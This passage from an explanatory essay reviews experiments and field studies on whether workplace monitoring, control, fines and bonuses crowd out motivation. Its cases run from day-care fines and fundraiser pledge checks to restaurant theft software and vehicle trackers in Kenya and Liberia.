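In the laboratory, average effort was 3.46 without control, 3.51 with the low minimum and 3.63 with the higher one. Online, it rose from 2.79 to 3.15 and then to 3.60. Control therefore raised effort very little in the laboratory and a good deal more online, as Frey would predict. Under the higher minimum, the two groups worked about equally hard. Without control, the students in the laboratory worked harder than the remote workers, in return for the principal's trust. Burdin and his co-authors likewise attribute the difference more to remote workers giving less in return for trust than to their minding control less.

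The three levels of control also allow a test of whether the loss comes from being controlled at all or grows with each further restriction. After allowing for what the minimum itself forced agents to do, the first step in the laboratory reduced effort by 0.44 of a level on average, and the second reduced it by a further 0.41. These similar reductions look more like marginal crowding than categorical crowding. The test is imperfect because, under the instructions, even free agents had to provide an effort of at least 1, which probably made the step from freedom to control seem smaller than it would at work.

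Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer point out that their version of distance was weak. Office workers share a building with their manager, but they also talk to them and come to like or dislike them. Two other experiments tried to create such ties, with different results. Riener and Wiederhold (2016) had some pairs first play a game that required coordination, while others did a task alone. Control then reduced effort more among the pairs who had played together. Masella, Meier and Zahn (2014), whose work Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer summarize, sorted people into groups by their taste in paintings and strengthened the groups with a team quiz. Control was about equally effective within groups and between them, although agents seemed to perceive it differently.

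Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer suggest that the coordination game gave people a good experience of each other and a chance to judge one another. An agent who only shares a label with a principal has much less reason to expect trust from that particular principal. If that is right, a firm that calls its staff a family takes a smaller risk when it starts monitoring them than a manager who has worked beside them for years.

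### Which results hold up?

Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer repeated Falk and Kosfeld's experiment with minimums of 5 and 10, using the original software with slight changes. Their 2010 draft covers 364 students, in two samples from Jena in Germany and one from Trento in Italy. The published version, also titled *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012), adds a fourth repetition. The repetitions largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but the costs were mostly small and rarely outweighed the gain from discipline. With the minimum of 10, between 41% and 45% of agents gave less under control, compared with 57% in the original. Between 57% and 83% of principals imposed that minimum, compared with 29% in the original.

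These repetitions weaken the case that control backfires on net, but each was small. The 364 students formed 182 pairs across three samples and two minimums, which left about 30 agents for each combination. Falk and Kosfeld had 70 or more. The American replication has the same limitation. Burdin and his co-authors found that control reduced the average transfer by 3.8 points, with a confidence interval from a gain of 0.7 to a loss of 8.2. That interval includes both no effect and the original loss of 5.5. The replications therefore have not shown that Falk and Kosfeld were wrong about the effect of a minimum of 10.

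De Chiara and his co-authors did find that control backfired on net, in an experiment whose design and hypotheses they had registered in advance. They set the minimum at 5, a deliberately weak form of control, because they wanted to compare reactions to the two superiors rather than test whether control is worthwhile overall. Each point a worker gave also created three points for others, compared with two in the original experiment. This may have made uncontrolled workers more generous, which left more room for control to reduce their giving.

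No large study has settled the question. FORRT's page on *The Hidden Costs of Control*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists only the replications by Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors, omitting the American one, and records the outcome as mixed.

The 2010 draft attributes the disagreement to differences between the participants. Economics students in Jena reacted more negatively to control than those in Trento, but students of other subjects did not differ significantly between the two places. Comparisons like these split small samples into smaller ones, so they are suggestive at best. Schmelz, Bowles and Ziegelmeyer (2023) provide better evidence that background matters. They compared East Germans raised under Communist rule with those who grew up after 1990, using West Germans of the same ages to account for the effect of age. They found that the liberalization of the East strongly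 encouraged a preference for autonomy. If upbringing can change how people feel about control, a result from one country's students may not hold for another country's workers.

All these samples include a sizeable group of people who give less when the person who benefits from their effort chooses to control them. In the one-off games with a minimum of 10, they made up between 41% and 57% of agents. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer used a stricter test, counting only those who reacted this way in most of the ten rounds, and found 28% in the laboratory and 17% online.

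A net loss of effort is much less dependable, because it also depends on how everyone else responds. In Burdin's ordinary game, the 16 agents who gave less under control withheld 279 points in total, while the 14 who gave more added 136. The second group would have had to be slightly more than twice as large to reverse the balance. In Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer's experiment, about half of all agents gave the least they could at every level of control in most rounds, and control never reduced average effort. An employer could not predict the outcome without knowing how many workers of each kind she has.

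Random assignment also makes these results harder to apply to workplaces. Riener and Wiederhold note that people who dislike control are unlikely to apply to a firm known for it, and likely to leave once they discover it. A closely supervised workforce may therefore contain fewer of them than a sample of students does, and show less crowding out. Control would still deprive the firm of good workers who left or never applied, but experiments with random assignment could not detect that loss.

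### Why people say more than they do

Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors found a mismatch between what people said about control and how they behaved under it, which affects how to read surveys about monitoring. After playing the game for money, participants answered Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, which describes workplaces where an employer either trusts staff or controls them and asks how motivated the reader would be. As in the original study, they reported significantly less motivation under control in every scenario, but many of them had shown little sign of this in the game minutes earlier.

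To test whether money explained the gap, they had another 228 students play the game for a flat fee, with points worth nothing. Hidden costs now outweighed the benefits of control at both minimums, probably because generosity no longer cost agents money. When points are worth money, an agent who gives 40 to a trusting principal earns less, so fewer agents do it and control has less goodwill to destroy. Questionnaire respondents can likewise promise devotion to a trusting employer without giving anything up. They may also be picturing a manager they know, whereas agents in the game face a stranger they will never meet.

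Money can't be the whole explanation, since Falk and Kosfeld paid their participants and still found a stronger reaction to the minimum of 5 than the flat-fee game produced. But the contrast is a reason to be cautious about workers' own forecasts. A call handler who says in a survey that recording has reduced her motivation may be describing her feelings accurately and still be handling calls as well as she did before.

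## When do bonuses and fines weaken motivation?

Most American firms in the OECD's survey use software to reward or penalize performance as well as to measure it. Money could weaken motivation even if nobody watches more closely. Researchers have tested this by changing what people receive or pay while keeping supervision the same.

### A fine for collecting children late

The best-known test, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), studied parents at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of more than ten minutes. Twelve weeks later they withdrew it without explanation. The centres had always recorded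 who came late, so the fine changed the cost of lateness but not the monitoring.

| Weeks | Late pick-ups per week, centres with the fine | Late pick-ups per week, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, no fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, fine withdrawn | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data can't decide between them. One is that parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service with a price. That price was low compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter earned. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high once the fine was gone. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a social norm, "Once a commodity,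 always a commodity."

In their other explanation, the parents' motives stay the same and their beliefs about the penalty change. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. They learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to expect, and its withdrawal gave them no reason to fear more.

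An employer who automates penalties could make the same mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a call handler thinks each skimped call carries a 2% chance of a disciplinary case that would cost her £500, an expected loss of £10. Her employer then announces that software will catch every skimped call and deduct £2 for it. If she takes this to be the whole penalty, her expected loss falls to £2, and she may skimp more even though she cares about her callers as much as before. So a rise in misconduct after a fine does not prove crowding out.

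The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005), he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers, according to extracts in Bet On It's *Revenge of the Game Theorist*. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment with some changes he had suggested, and the managers of the ten centres agreed to take his calls. Lateness again rose under the fine and rose further after the fine ended. This time the researchers had figures for each family, and the largest increases came from families who had often been late before. Under Frey's theory, the largest change should have come from people who had been doing more than they had to. The pattern fits better with families treating the fine as a low price, although those who were always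 punctual may have had little use for the extra time.

Both Haifa studies are by the same two economists, and a fine had the opposite effect in Asnières-sur-Seine, a suburb of Paris. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) found that late pick-ups at the town's 32 municipal centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, the first year of the fine. The town had consulted parents and explained that lateness was a burden on staff. The fine depended on the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases, so parents could not assume that the fine was the worst that would happen. The study had no comparison group, and the town introduced all these measures at once, so it's impossible to say which part worked. Lateness was also much rarer there before the fine, at about 0.6% of pick-ups compared with roughly 5%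 in the fined Haifa centres. In online surveys describing the day-care case, respondents also say that a fine would make them more punctual, but they have nothing at stake when they answer.

### Small payments

Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) ran a similar test with rewards in *Pay Enough*. They gave 160 students 60 shekels each to spend 45 minutes on 50 questions like those in a university entrance test. One group received nothing more, and the others earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer. In a second experiment, pairs of high-school students collected charity donations door to door. Some pairs were promised no payment, and others were promised 1% or 10% of what they collected.

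| Payment | Correct answers out of 50 | Shekels collected per pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 239 |
| Small (0.1 shekels an answer, or 1%) | 23.1 | 154 |
| Larger (1 shekel an answer, or 10%) | 34.7 | 219 |
| Largest (3 shekels an answer) | 34.1 | not tested |

In both experiments, people offered a small payment did worse than people offered none. This looks like categorical crowding, in which the mere presence of a payment reduces motivation. On the test, the payment needed to match unpaid performance appears to lie somewhere between 0.1 and 1 shekel. Even the collectors offered 10% did no better than those offered nothing.

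Most students who were asked to act as employers apparently did not expect a small bonus to weaken motivation. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer their worker gave, and asked them to choose between paying the worker 0.1 shekels of it and paying nothing. Of these, 46 chose to pay. By contrast, most of Falk and Kosfeld's principals had realized that control might offend people.

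Both drops are uncertain, since they are significant only at the 10% level (*p* = 0.088 for the test and 0.098 for the collection). On the test, much of the difference came from students who barely tried. Of the 40 students on the small payment, 11 scored below 16, compared with 6 of the 40 unpaid students. Without the students who scored below 16, the paid group averages 30.7 and the unpaid group 33.1, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The blog Decision Science News also notes that scores varied at least as much within a group as between groups. The widest gap between two groups' medians was 13 answers, the same as the gap between the lower and upper quartiles among those paid 1 shekel. The evidence from the collectors is somewhat stronger. The ten best pairs on 1% collected 316 shekels on average and the ten best unpaid pairs 439, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

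### The dispute over rewards

Psychologists have argued since Deci's puzzle experiment about how common such losses are. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Its main measure was how much people kept doing an activity when they were free to stop. Rewards for taking part lowered this by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing the task by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. A drop of 0.40 means about two-thirds of unrewarded people did more than the average rewarded person. Reported interest fell less, by 0.15 to 0.17 for the first two kinds of reward. Praise increased motivation.

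An earlier meta-analysis by Judy Cameron and David Pierce had found that rewards do little to undermine intrinsic motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called it seriously flawed. By then, both sides accepted that a tangible reward can reduce motivation for an interesting task if it is promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance. Cameron's side also found that rewards increase motivation for dull tasks, where there is little interest to lose. The two sides still disagreed about rewards that depend on the level of performance, which Cameron's side found to be harmless or even helpful. This unresolved disagreement matters most here because a bonus based on a call score is a reward of this kind.

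An employer also cares how well people work while the money is on offer, which few of these experiments measured. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) examined this in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, using 183 samples with more than 212,000 people. They combined their results with an earlier meta-analysis of financial incentives to estimate how well intrinsic motivation and incentives each predict performance when the other is taken into account. The estimates are standardized, and 0 means no predictive value.

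| Performance | Intrinsic motivation | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Quality | 0.35 | 0.06 |

Cerasoli and his co-authors found that incentives predicted how much people did but hardly how well they did it. A bonus might therefore get call-centre staff to handle more calls an hour without making them any kinder to callers. Intrinsic motivation also correlated less with performance where rewards depended directly on performance (0.30) than where the link was indirect (0.45). They read this as a form of crowding out, though the 0.45 figure is based on only eight samples. The results for intrinsic motivation are correlations, and people may come to enjoy a job because they are good at it.

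### Tests outside the laboratory

In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022) reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and questioned the quality of their evidence. None of the tests reported time spent, output and output per minute together. Someone who solves the same number of puzzles in less time looks less motivated when judged by time spent and more productive when judged by output per minute, so a researcher could reach either conclusion by choosing which measure to report. The typical sample was only 15 people.

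For their own test, they recruited volunteers to taste and rate cookies without telling them it was a study. Esteves-Sorenson described the results to Madrian in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*. In the first session, people paid 75 cents a cookie rated 62% more cookies than unpaid volunteers. In the second session nobody was paid, and those who had lost their pay still rated slightly more cookies than those who had never been paid. However, their ratings seemed sloppier, which an employer who counted only cookies would have missed. Esteves-Sorenson interprets the sloppiness as low morale or retaliation after an unexpected loss, since pay did not harm performance in a third group who knew from the start that it would stop.

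The largest review of economic experiments found that financial incentives did not generally worsen performance, but did not reliably improve it either. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, collected 1,568 estimates from 44 studies and corrected them for researchers' tendency to publish striking results. After this correction, the effect of incentives on performance was close to zero in field experiments, and in the laboratory it was a tiny correlation of 0.07. A near-zero average could still combine gains in some settings with losses in others, as in the two day-care cases.

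Research on blood donation shows how hard it is to establish whether payment weakens moral motivation. Deschamps and Pénin recount that researchers first suspected payment could discourage the behaviour it rewards when studies in the early 1970s found that moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students offered, while larger ones increased it again. Cala et al. pooled experiments that included some on blood donation. They found that incentives did even less for prosocial behaviour than for work or games, but they found no sign that payment generally drives donors away.

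### When the bonus depends on beating colleagues

Even if a bonus leaves people's motives intact, it gives them a reason to cheat. Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, varied the pay of more than 80 call-centre workers and examined over 6,500 calls to donors. Compared with a fixed wage, pay based on performance relative to colleagues raised productivity but also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. Under such a scheme, a worker gains as much from lowering a colleague's result as from improving her own, so this behaviour can be explained without any loss of goodwill.

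Goodwill probably did play a part, because adding an unexpected bonus substantially reduced the misbehaviour. A surprise payment doesn't obviously change what workers can gain by cheating, so it most likely changed how they felt about the employer. Firms that tie pay to a performance leaderboard may get both higher output and sabotage.

### A price, a reward or an insult

*Pay for Performance* (2021) argues that money has negative effects only under specific conditions, most of which are uncommon in organizations. One condition is that people already have a reason to behave well, as did the parents who did not want to take advantage of a teacher and the teenagers who collected for charity.

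The size of the payment matters too. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (Dorner and Lancsar, 2023) reports an experiment with members of the general public in which low pay worked as well as high pay, and high pay strongly crowded out effort among the people who were most motivated to begin with. The effect of size may therefore differ from what Gneezy and Rustichini's title, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, implies. If these results hold at work, a bonus large enough to motivate an indifferent call handler could reduce the effort of the one who most wants to help bereaved callers.

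The size of a payment may matter partly because participants take the payment rule as a signal of what the activity is for, an idea that Dessi and Rustichini (2011) discuss. If the rule includes no payment per answer, the flat fee seems to cover an honest effort, whereas a rate of 0.1 shekels an answer suggests that the experimenter is buying answers one at a time and puts little value on them. Gneezy and Rustichini add that an insulting sum need not be small in itself. A professor offered an extra $200 a month for accepting a smaller office may be more annoyed than one offered nothing.

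The same deduction from a call handler's pay could therefore have different effects depending on how she understands it. If the software takes £2 for each call that fails on empathy, she may conclude that she is allowed to be brusque as long as she pays £2. She is less likely to think so if her manager explains how brusque calls hurt bereaved people and follows up repeated failures in person, as Asnières did with its parents. A bonus also may not make up for any harm done by automated judging, since in one experiment performance pay did not offset the effect of AI evaluation.

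## Does monitoring improve the conduct it measures?

Employers often introduce monitoring to deal with a particular problem, such as theft or fake sales. Field studies of these problems give the clearest evidence that monitoring can work in real jobs, because researchers could count the misconduct directly instead of asking workers about it.

### Who cheats when the checks stop?

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, studied an American firm whose staff telephoned people to ask for charitable donations. Callers earned a bonus for pledges above a target, and the firm paid it before the donations arrived, so a caller could raise her pay by inventing a pledge. To discourage this, head office rang back some of the people who had supposedly pledged. If someone denied pledging, the firm deducted the pledge from the caller's weekly bonus and told her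 supervisor.

Each check cost as much as the original call, so the firm wanted to know how few it could make. In June 1994 it cut the share of pledges it checked from 10% to 5% at 12 of its 16 sites. At the other four it secretly checked 25%, to get an accurate count of bad pledges, but passed on only some of the results. Callers at one of these sites continued to see results for 10% of their pledges, while callers at another saw none at all. Neither the callers nor their immediate supervisors knew about the experiment. Callers could judge the risk of getting caught only from deductions from their own pay and from what colleagues told them.

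The firm called a pledge suspicious if the telephone number was disconnected or the supposed donor denied making a promise. If the donor had changed their mind, the firm attributed the loss to bad luck. The table shows the number of suspicious pledges in the first two weeks for callers the researchers had surveyed at the four sites.

| Share of pledges with results reported to callers | Callers surveyed | Suspicious pledges, first week | Suspicious pledges, second week | Callers whose number rose |
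|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39 | 81 | 124 | 16 |
| 2% | 40 | 32 | 11 | 4 |
| 5% | 50 | 41 | 54 | 11 |
| 10% (no change) | 27 | 17 | 28 | 9 |

At the site with no visible checks, suspicious pledges rose by half in a week. Innocent cancellations there fell from 40 to 27, so fickle donors alone don't explain the rise. But suspicious pledges also rose where the visible check rate stayed at 10%, and they fell where it dropped to 2%. Two weeks of data from four sites is not enough to show a consistent relationship between checks and cheating.

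Weekly figures from all 16 sites are better evidence. After a week with no visible checks, the ratio of suspicious to genuine pledges was about 3 percentage points higher than after a week with 25% checked. That is a large increase, since the ratio averaged 2% over the whole period. The other reductions in checking had smaller effects.

Most callers did not take advantage. Even at the site with no visible checks, 23 of the 39 callers had no more suspicious pledges in the second week than in the first. Over the whole experiment, the median caller had almost no suspicious pledges, while a caller at the 95th percentile had about 3 to 10 a week. Many callers presumably valued honesty enough not to need checking. Others may not have noticed the change, because a caller who rarely had a pledge deducted would see nothing unusual in a week without deductions.

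The survey had also asked callers whether the firm cared about them, took advantage of them and was a good place to work. Among callers with better opinions of the firm, each suspicious pledge that went unreported in the first week was associated with 0.89 more suspicious pledges in the second. Among those with worse opinions, the figure was 1.60. Fear of losing the job does not seem to explain the difference, because callers who expected to struggle to find an equivalent job responded more strongly than the others (1.31 against 0.73), although they had more to lose.

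These figures may exaggerate how much callers responded to their fake pledges going unreported. A habitual cheat will have unreported fakes one week and further fakes the next, whatever the firm does. Nagin and colleagues still found 0.7 to 0.8 extra suspicious pledges for each unreported one when they used only variation from the firm's own changes to checking, over all the weeks. They did not repeat the comparison by attitude this way, so part of the gap between callers who resented the firm and those who did not may exist only because the resentful callers cheated more habitually.

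The experiment provides good evidence of a disciplining effect but little evidence about crowding out. The callers had known about the checks since the firm hired them, so any goodwill that checking destroys was probably already gone. They also could not take the reduction in checks as a sign of trust, because nobody told them about it. A firm that announced fewer checks might gain goodwill that this one could not.

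### Changing behaviour or replacing people?

Monitoring can reduce misconduct by changing how people behave or by driving out the culprits. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) separates these two effects using records from 392 American restaurants in five chains. The restaurants had installed Restaurant Guard, a program that searches till records for signs of theft. In the most common trick, a server takes a customer's payment for a drink, then moves the drink to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing. The first customer's payment now matches no sale, so the server can keep it. Each week the program sent managers the names of servers whose records showed blatant cases.

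The restaurants did not adopt the program at random, but the timing depended on the vendor's installation schedule, not on how much theft each restaurant had. The researchers could therefore compare restaurants that had the program with those still waiting for it. The vendor also ran the program on older records, which revealed thefts committed before managers could see them.

After installation, the theft the program could identify fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%. Drink sales, the main source of theft, rose by 10.5%, and tips rose by 0.3 percentage points from an average of 14.8% of the bill. The revenue gain is more than 100 times the fall in identified theft. Either the program stopped a lot of theft it could not identify, or servers started selling more.

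Pierce and colleagues favour the second explanation. A server who can no longer steal can replace the lost income by selling more drinks and earning better tips. Here the effect described by the multitasking argument benefits the employer, because theft had competed for the server's attention with work the restaurant wanted done. Managers who spent less time looking for thieves may also have had more time to improve service.

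Theft fell about as much among servers who worked at the same restaurant before and after installation as it did overall. Servers with a record of theft became more likely to leave, but not particularly in the two weeks after an alert, so most of those who left probably did so by choice. Few managers wanted to fire people, because training replacements was expensive and they would have had to dismiss a large part of their staff. The published version of *Cleaning House* also attributes the gains mainly to changed behaviour rather than turnover.

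The restaurants began receiving weekly rankings of servers' productivity at the same time as the monitoring began, and the rankings alone could have raised sales. Bartenders were not ranked but showed similar gains, so the rankings are probably not the main explanation. Servers may also have switched to kinds of theft that do not appear in till records, such as taking food home.

*On the incentive effects of monitoring* (Boly, 2011) found that monitoring significantly raised effort both in a laboratory in Montreal and in the field in Ouagadougou, where participants did not know they were in an experiment. It used a real task, which people were more likely to want to do well than the one in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, where agents only gave away points. Monitoring might be expected to have a worse effect on work that people care about than on theft by restaurant servers, who are unlikely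 to lose much intrinsic motivation for not stealing.

### Trackers in minibuses and lorries

Two experiments with vehicle trackers found large gains on average but opposite effects on trust. In Nairobi, the driver of a privately owned minibus owes the owner a fixed sum each day, about $31 at the start of the study, and keeps most of the fares above it. The owner pays for repairs, so the driver gains from avoiding traffic by taking a short cut over a rough road, even if it breaks the shock absorbers. For *Monitoring in Small Firms*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) fitted minibuses with trackers and gave randomly chosen owners access to the data through an app.

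*Monitoring in Target Contracts* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports monthly results for 255 minibuses. By the sixth month, daily repair costs were 46% lower for owners with the app. Their drivers kept closer to licensed routes and worked almost an hour and a half longer each day, in a job that already took about 14 hours. Owners' profits were about 12% higher in the fourth and fifth months. Revenue hardly changed, so profits rose mainly because drivers did less damage to the vehicles.

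UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024) reports that 98% of the drivers said at the end of the study that they preferred working with the tracker. Their income had not risen, but they valued a better relationship with the owner. Before the trackers, owners were so suspicious that careful drivers struggled to convince them of their care. Frey's theory predicts that monitoring offends people by signalling distrust. Here the distrust already existed, and the tracker gave good drivers a way to show it was unwarranted.

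By the 2021 paper's estimates, monitoring reduced the value of the job to drivers by about 7%, mostly because the new way of working was more burdensome. That calculation doesn't include the value of being trusted. The experiment also can't show how people react to being recorded, because drivers in both groups knew their minibuses had trackers, and only the owners' access to the data differed.

In Liberia, the lorry drivers with the most to lose from tracking were those whose managers already trusted them. De Rochambeau (2017), in *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation*, offered free trackers for randomly chosen lorries belonging to 62 companies. Rain and mud make journey times so unpredictable that managers cannot tell from a late arrival whether the driver was at fault. With trackers, drivers completed their journeys 58% faster on average, partly by taking shorter breaks, and had no more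 accidents or repairs. The speeds come from interviews, because the untracked lorries had no device to record them. However, managers and drivers gave similar estimates, and the drivers disliked the trackers, so they had no reason to exaggerate the benefit.

Even so, managers refused the free tracker for 35% of the lorries selected. They tended to refuse it for drivers who were already fast, followed company rules and got on well with their manager. De Rochambeau suggests that such drivers work hard partly to earn the manager's good opinion. A tracker takes away that reason, because a driver who works hard under surveillance cannot show that he would have worked hard without it.

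The results partly support this. Among the third of drivers whom managers were least likely to choose for tracking, monitoring lowered managers' ratings of how well they followed rules and cared for the lorry. These drivers also said they liked the job less. VoxDev's *How monitoring workers can backfire* (2023) reports that tracking raised effort on average but broke the trust between managers and good drivers.

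The evidence of harm is much weaker than the evidence of the average gain. It comes from roughly 50 drivers, many of whose lorries never received a tracker, and from ratings out of ten, and it concerns conduct that the tracker did not record directly. The tracker could show speed, but the paper's findings on speed conflict. According to the abstract, the best drivers improved least, but according to a later passage, drivers who had been faster improved more. The evidence therefore does not prove that tracking made the measured conduct worse overall, even among the most motivated drivers.

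### What do the averages show?

Reviews that pool many studies are much less favourable to monitoring. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, by Ravid and colleagues, combined 94 samples with 23,461 workers. It found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, but did find that monitoring increases stress.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, found much the same across 70 samples. They had predicted that monitoring would improve performance, as an earlier meta-analysis had found. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The last column of the table converts these into the chance that a randomly chosen monitored worker scores higher than an unmonitored one, which would be 50% if there were no relationship.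 The conversion assumes equal numbers of each and scores that follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | Chance that the monitored worker scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | 44% |
| Stress | 0.11 | 56% |
| Performance | −0.01 | 49% |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | 55% |

The effects on stress and satisfaction are small, but they still count against monitoring because performance does not improve on average. The result for counterproductive behaviour is more surprising, because employers say they monitor partly to prevent some of it. This behaviour covers wasting the employer's resources, working less than agreed and humiliating colleagues.

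### How can both be right?

The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. Researchers studying the fundraising firm, the restaurants and the minibus owners measured a known and expensive problem in each case. A meta-analysis combines many kinds of performance, including some that leave little room for improvement. Siegel and colleagues mention an experiment in which undergraduates spent five minutes putting wooden pegs in a box. The students had no job to lose and no settled habit of cutting corners. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably understate the relationships found in the field. Many of the field studies come from call centres, where the work is already highly standardized.

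A correlation also looks small when few people misbehave, even if monitoring works well. Suppose that 2% of unmonitored workers invent sales and that monitoring stops every one of them. With equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored workers, the correlation between monitoring and inventing sales would be only about −0.10. Most of the fundraisers hardly cheated, so even a very effective check would have changed the typical caller's behavior little.

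That can explain a weak correlation but not one that is zero or has the wrong sign. Surveys can produce those results because, as Bénabou and Tirole warned, employers tend to put the most pressure on the workers they expect to do least. In an invented example, half the drivers at a Liberian company average 28 kilometres an hour and the other half 16. The manager puts trackers on the slow half, who speed up to 24. A survey would then find that tracked drivers are slower than untracked ones, even though the trackers made them 50% faster. Similarly, if employers monitor because of theft, monitoring could appear to cause theft. This problem can't explain weak results in laboratory experiments that assign monitoring at random.

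In some of those experiments, monitoring may have done little because participants lost nothing if they were caught. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (Belot and Schröder, 2016) reports an experiment that hired students to identify euro coins and varied both the checking and the penalty for mistakes. Monitoring improved the quality of the work only when the penalties were harsh. By contrast, the fundraisers lost part of their bonus for a denied pledge, and a Nairobi driver who displeased the owner might not get the minibus the next day. Restaurant managers seldom dismissed anyone, but servers could not be sure of that.

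For monitoring to improve conduct, workers also have to notice that somebody is checking. In a field experiment in Kenya, *Conspicuous monitoring and remote work* found that making the monitors' activity more visible improved remote workers' performance on parts of the job that did not directly affect their pay, even though neither the pay nor the monitoring technology had changed. A system that records everything may have little effect if managers never comment on what it records, because workers gradually learn that nobody acts on the recordings.

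The pooled averages may also combine gains among idle workers with losses among conscientious ones. The field studies may overstate the benefits of monitoring, since a firm with serious theft has more to gain than most and striking results are easier to publish than null ones. An employer who has evidence of invented sales and will act on what the checks find can reasonably expect more than the pooled estimate of zero, but one whose staff already do the job well, like the median fundraiser, should not expect the gains the restaurants made.

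## What happens to unmeasured work, and after monitoring stops?

The restaurants looked for missing sales, and the fundraising firm looked for fake pledges. An employer that measures only the problem it wants to fix can't tell whether staff have become less careful about the rest of the job. To detect such a decline, researchers have to record work that the supervision doesn't cover, and keep recording after the supervision ends.

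### A check that anyone could evade

Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control*, designed a check with almost no power to discipline anyone, so that any harm to motivation would be easy to see. They hired 693 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where employers post short jobs, and didn't tell them that the job was an experiment. Each worker received 20 photographs of lacrosse matches, declared whether each was readable and, if it was, entered five pieces of information about it. The employer had promised each worker a flat dollar for the job, whatever the quality of the work.

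Everyone then received another 20 pictures for another dollar. About half worked on the same terms as before. The others learned that a computer would count the pictures they declared unreadable and that they would lose the dollar if they declared more than eight. Only two pictures in each set were unreadable, so honest workers could easily stay within the limit. Lazy workers could too, by calling every picture readable and typing in anything.

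Both groups did worse on the second set, perhaps because they were tired. Workers without the limit solved 0.8 fewer pictures than on the first set, and workers with it solved 1.5 fewer. The difference of 0.7 pictures is 5.5% of what the workers with the limit would otherwise have solved. They skipped about 0.3 fewer readable pictures than the workers without it, but got about one more wrong. An employer who looked only at the number the computer checked would have thought the limit was working.

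Multitasking, the shift of effort towards whatever the employer rewards, probably explains little of this loss. Workers took about 20 seconds per picture, so attempting an extra 0.3 of a picture used about six seconds of a seven-minute job.

The loss came mainly from people who had worked hard without any check, as Frey's theory predicts. Herz and Zihlmann measured motivation by how long each worker had spent on the first set, since workers gave up time they could have spent on other paid jobs. Those above the median solved 8.7% fewer pictures because of the limit, while those below it showed no significant loss. Two other measures of motivation gave similar but less clear results. Workers who had reopened the instructions during the first set solved 9.6% fewer pictures, against 4.2% fewer for those who hadn't. The loss was 8.9% for lacrosse players and fans and 4.7% for everyone else, but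 that gap could easily be chance.

The loss also depended on the difficulty of the picture. There was no significant change on the easiest third, but workers solved 8.3% fewer of the middle third and 20.5% fewer of the hardest third. Because workers solved so few of the hardest pictures anyway, the 20.5% drop amounts to only about a quarter of a picture per worker, slightly less than the number lost on the middle third.

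Still, a small drop in quality on hard tasks can be expensive. A call handler might answer simple questions about wills as well as ever but take less care over the one estate with a missing will and heirs in two countries. Her average score would barely change, yet a mistake on that estate could cost the client far more than a brusque answer to a simple question.

The experiment isolates the negative effect of control and does not measure the net effect of good monitoring. Herz and Zihlmann expect even moderately effective checks to improve performance overall, at least where extra easy work can make up for lost difficult work. They caution that they imposed the limit on people who had already worked without one, so new recruits to a firm that has always had checks might react differently. But these workers had known their employer for only about seven minutes, so either an implicit contract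 of the kind Frey describes forms very quickly, or the workers were reacting to something else, such as the loss of freedom itself.

### Retaliation or lack of time?

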